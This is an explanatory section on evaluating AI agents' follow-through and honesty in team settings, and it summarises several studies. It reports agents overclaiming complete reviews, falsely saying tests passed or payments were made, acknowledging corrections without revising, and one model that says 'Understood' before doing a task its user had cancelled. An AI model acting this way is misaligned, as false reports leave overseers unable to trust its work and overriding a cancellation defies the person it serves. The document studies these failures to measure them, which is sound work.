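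### Acknowledging a correction and acting on it

In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests, then clarified the requests in a later turn. In their opening illustration, an assistant polishes a memo as if for a board meeting, then learns that it is for engineers examining a failed launch. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the boardroom tone.

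One of the two models judged whether each had acknowledged the clarification and whether it had revised its work.

| Task | Acknowledged | Revised | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | −10.3 |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | +3.1 |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | +7.1 |

The gap appeared mainly in coding, where an early assumption can shape a program's whole structure. In writing, the models often revised their work without saying so. The gap also didn't appear in every model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash revised slightly more often than it acknowledged.

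Subtracting one average from the other can understate how often the model says "understood" and changes nothing, because sessions where it revises silently cancel those out. The published averages are consistent with 7.6 to 14.5 percent of acknowledgments leading to no revision in coding, and 0 to 6.8 percent in writing. Checking whether each acknowledgment led to a revision would give the exact figures.

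A model can also revise only part of its work. In a small follow-up, Lin and colleagues told models to discard their earlier assumptions and start again. The judge then found no traces of the old interpretation, and the success rate rose from 17.5 to 27.5 percent. If each rate comes from 40 attempts, the increase is from 7 successes to 11, which could easily be chance.

### False reports and missing ones

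Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files, then compared the agents' reports with a log of what they had read. The standard was lenient, since one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of runs. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete runs they claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5 percent they didn't mention the gap.

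The false claims mattered, because agents that made them missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

Checking only what an agent reports would give a misleading ranking. When its reviews were incomplete, Grok 4.6 claimed full coverage 10 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for Claude Opus 5. But Grok left the gap out of another 66 percent of those reports, compared with none for Opus, so it misled the reader more often overall. An evaluator therefore also needs a list of what the agent should have reported, meaning anything it knew that its partner needed and couldn't see.

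Agents sometimes make false reports even when the correct information is available to them. In the vending businesses, the agent could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against the bank ledger, and in 73 percent of those cases it had read the ledger within the previous simulated day.

### What other evaluations miss

*Bridging Talk and Thought* compares four existing ways to analyse teamwork. The table summarises that comparison and applies each approach to the quiet agent's hour.

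| Approach | What it captures | What it misses | In the quiet agent's hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue acts | What speakers mean to do with their utterances | Who sets the goal, tracks progress and owns the plan | Finds five commitments, but not which one failed |
| Outcome benchmarks | Whether the team succeeded | The interaction behind the result | Shows whether a tank overflowed, but not the false report about valve six |
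| Lists of failure types | Faults that recur across teams | Early signs of trouble | Finds the broken promise if it caused a failure, but not the three kept ones |
| Regulation coding | Who plans, monitors and evaluates the work | Comparisons across subjects, and talk between people and AI | Shows that Ana set the goals, but not whether the agent met them |

The five measures would fill some of these gaps, but they don't show who does the planning. An agent could keep every promise and still leave all the thinking to Ana. *Bridging Talk and Thought* found something similar in conversations with an AI assistant, which seldom started any planning, goal setting or monitoring.

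### Designing a sound test

That finding is hard to interpret because the human teams and the human-AI teams had different tasks. The human teams ranked survival equipment or built structures in Minecraft, for example, while people working with an AI assistant planned courses, trips and fitness routines. A sound test would give human, mixed and all-AI teams the same task, with the same information, tools and time to talk.

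Agents should also work with unfamiliar partners, including people and agents built on other companies' models. Two copies of one model may share assumptions that an unfamiliar partner wouldn't, and so manage without checking them. Familiarity may matter for people too, as it seemed to in the search for coloured boxes.

An evaluator has to remove or alter some messages to learn whether they made a difference, because team success alone can't show this. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), a study of agents that exchange internal model states instead of words, found that similar overall effects can come from components that work against each other.

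*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) compares three versions of the same situation, in which an agent about to act gets a teammate's real message, a placebo in the same format, or no message. On tasks the agent could have completed alone within the rules, real messages raised violations by 16.4 percentage points over the placebo and by 20.3 over no message. The placebo itself therefore seems to have added about four points, which would have been mistaken for an effect of the content if the paper had compared only teams with and without messages.

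An evaluator can also test a message's influence by reversing its conclusion. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), agents received a teammate's original message, one with the opposite conclusion, or none. A wrong message changed an otherwise correct answer in up to 32 percent of cases. Because a message can influence a teammate without helping, evaluators should record whether each message moved the recipient towards the right action.

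*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a message's effect by replaying recorded decisions with the message removed or replaced with unrelated text, which takes less compute than full runs. A replay shows only the effect on the next decision, so the evaluator still needs some full runs.

People should check a sample of the labels and of the verdicts on whether each promise was kept. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) had a language model judge whether logs supported coding agents' claims about their own work. One agent, for example, reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files. Of 99 claims, the model judged 67 percent to be supported and a human coder judged 36 percent to be, so a truth score based on the model would have been nearly twice as high.

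Finally, the evaluator should report task success alongside the measures, because an agent can be honest and reliable while doing nothing useful.

### Teams that say little

A team that makes no promises has no follow-through rate, because the calculation would divide by zero. Scoring it as zero would penalise the silent household robots, which finished more jobs than the talking ones. The evaluator should leave the rate blank and look at task success and missing reports. If the pumps ran well and Ana could see everything she needed on her panel, the agent should not lose marks for staying silent.

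The same reasoning applies to an agent that corrects a valve setting without saying "okay", provided that Ana can see the change.

### Promises an agent should drop

Evaluators should count an announced step as a commitment only if someone was relying on it, because an agent can change its plan without breaking a promise. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents in real coding sessions abandoned about 28 percent of the steps they had announced. Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan.

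Facts can also change after a real promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated workplace chat. An agent promised one person that it would do something, for example book a room once the agenda was final. In most versions, someone then tried to call off the task. The right response depended on who spoke and what they said.

| What happens after the promise | What the agent should do |
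|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Keep it |
| The person owed, or someone they chose to decide, cancels | Drop it |
| Another colleague cancels | Keep it, or ask the person owed |
| A colleague says that the person owed has cancelled | Ask the person owed |
| A colleague says that the job is impossible | Check, and if it is true, drop the job and tell the person owed |

Without a written policy on who could cancel a promised task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still did the task in 69 percent of runs after the person it had made the promise to directly cancelled it. In transcripts, it replied "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday" and then booked the room a few turns later. A simple follow-through rate would count this as a success. GPT-6.1 Sol never did the task after such a cancellation, but it dropped the promise in 83 percent of runs when a colleague with no authority cancelled.

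An evaluator needs to count both errors, since an agent could avoid the first by dropping every commitment and the second by dropping none. Wei and colleagues also found that a written record of promises helped agents keep track of them. With a one-paragraph policy, GPT-6 Luna responded correctly in 49 percent of cases, and keeping its own list of commitments raised this to 83 percent.

The quiet agent's broken promise shows how this changes a score. If Ana had cancelled the job on valve six at 10:25, the agent would have been right to leave the valve open, and its follow-through rate would be three out of three. If the valve's stem had snapped at 10:22, the agent could have met its obligation by telling her at once. In either case, its 10:31 report that valve six was shut would be false.
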